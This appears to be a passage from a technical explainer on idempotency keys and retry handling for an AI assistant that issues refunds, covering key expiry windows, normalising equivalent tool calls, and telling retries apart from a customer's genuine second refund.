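A service can reject some repeated actions even without a key. In the tests with lost or delayed replies, the simpler designs repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change of case status. The service accepted that change only if the case still had the expected earlier status, so the second attempt failed. A payment service could accept a refund only if the order has had none, although this would block the second refund for a customer who is owed two.

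Services also delete old keys. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes for its billing service. If the assistant crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday, the ledger still has the right key for the unfinished refund, but sending it could pay the customer twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to retry with the same key and arguments for 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. The ledger should store the service's time limit with the key and stop automatic retries once that limit passes.

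### When two calls are the same action

A ledger can miss a repeated request if the assistant writes it differently the second time. The assistant might request "$500" for order 4127 the first time and "500.00 USD" for order "#4127" the second. Software that compares the text would treat these as different refunds.

A simple method is to compute the key from the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a "time bucket", the block of time in which the call falls. The key stays the same for most quick retries, but it changes if the retry falls in the next block or comes from another agent. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead has each tool's author list the arguments that identify an action, and uses a 24-hour window by default. The author of a refund tool could list the order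 and the amount but leave out the explanatory note, which a model may word differently each time.

CapLease converts each call to a standard form that someone has written for that tool. Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. The number of equivalent pairs wrongly treated as different fell from 45 (13.9%) to three (0.9%). None of the pairs with different effects were treated as the same. CapLease refuses a call if its meaning is unclear, so some legitimate calls may have to wait for a person.

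These results cover only tools that already had written rules, and each new tool needs its own. The rules can also be hard to agree on. For example, a refund to the customer's card and store credit for the same amount are different payments, but an assistant that couldn't confirm the refund might offer the credit as a substitute.

### When Dana wants a second refund

Identical calls can also come from two separate decisions. Suppose order 4127 contains two lamps at $200 each. On Monday morning, the warehouse confirms that one is broken, and Dana asks for a $200 refund. That afternoon, the warehouse finds that the other is broken too, and she asks for another $200 refund. Both calls contain the same order number and amount.

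A key computed only from the call's contents makes the second refund look like a retry. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a blog post, calls this a trap for agents, which may repeat a call either because the first attempt failed or because they want a new result. With the 24-hour window in *Agent-First Tool API*, the payment service would return Monday morning's result. The assistant would report success and the customer would be $200 short, an error that is harder to notice than a refusal.

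CapLease distinguishes the two refunds by Dana's confirmations. The action σ is the same, but the afternoon confirmation is a new event, so the ledger creates a new record with its own key. A retry of the morning refund still maps to the morning record. As long as each confirmation corresponds to a separate decision, the company no longer has to guess from the wording whether Dana wants another refund.

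A lost reply can break that link. If the assistant can't confirm the $500 refund and asks Dana to approve it again, she may assume the first attempt failed and click "approve". If the host records her click as a new event, she has authorised a second refund without meaning to. Xu and colleagues require that retries of the same confirmation request return the same event, but the host has to recognise that its new prompt is a retry. When an earlier refund with the same order and amount is still unresolved, the host could show it to Dana and ask whether she wants to check its status or pay another $500.

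Dana doesn't click to approve each refund under a standing approval, so the company could instead allow one refund per warehouse damage report number. Two broken lamps would then produce two reports and two refunds, however often the assistant retried either call. But if two workers each filed a report on the same lamp, the customer would be refunded twice.
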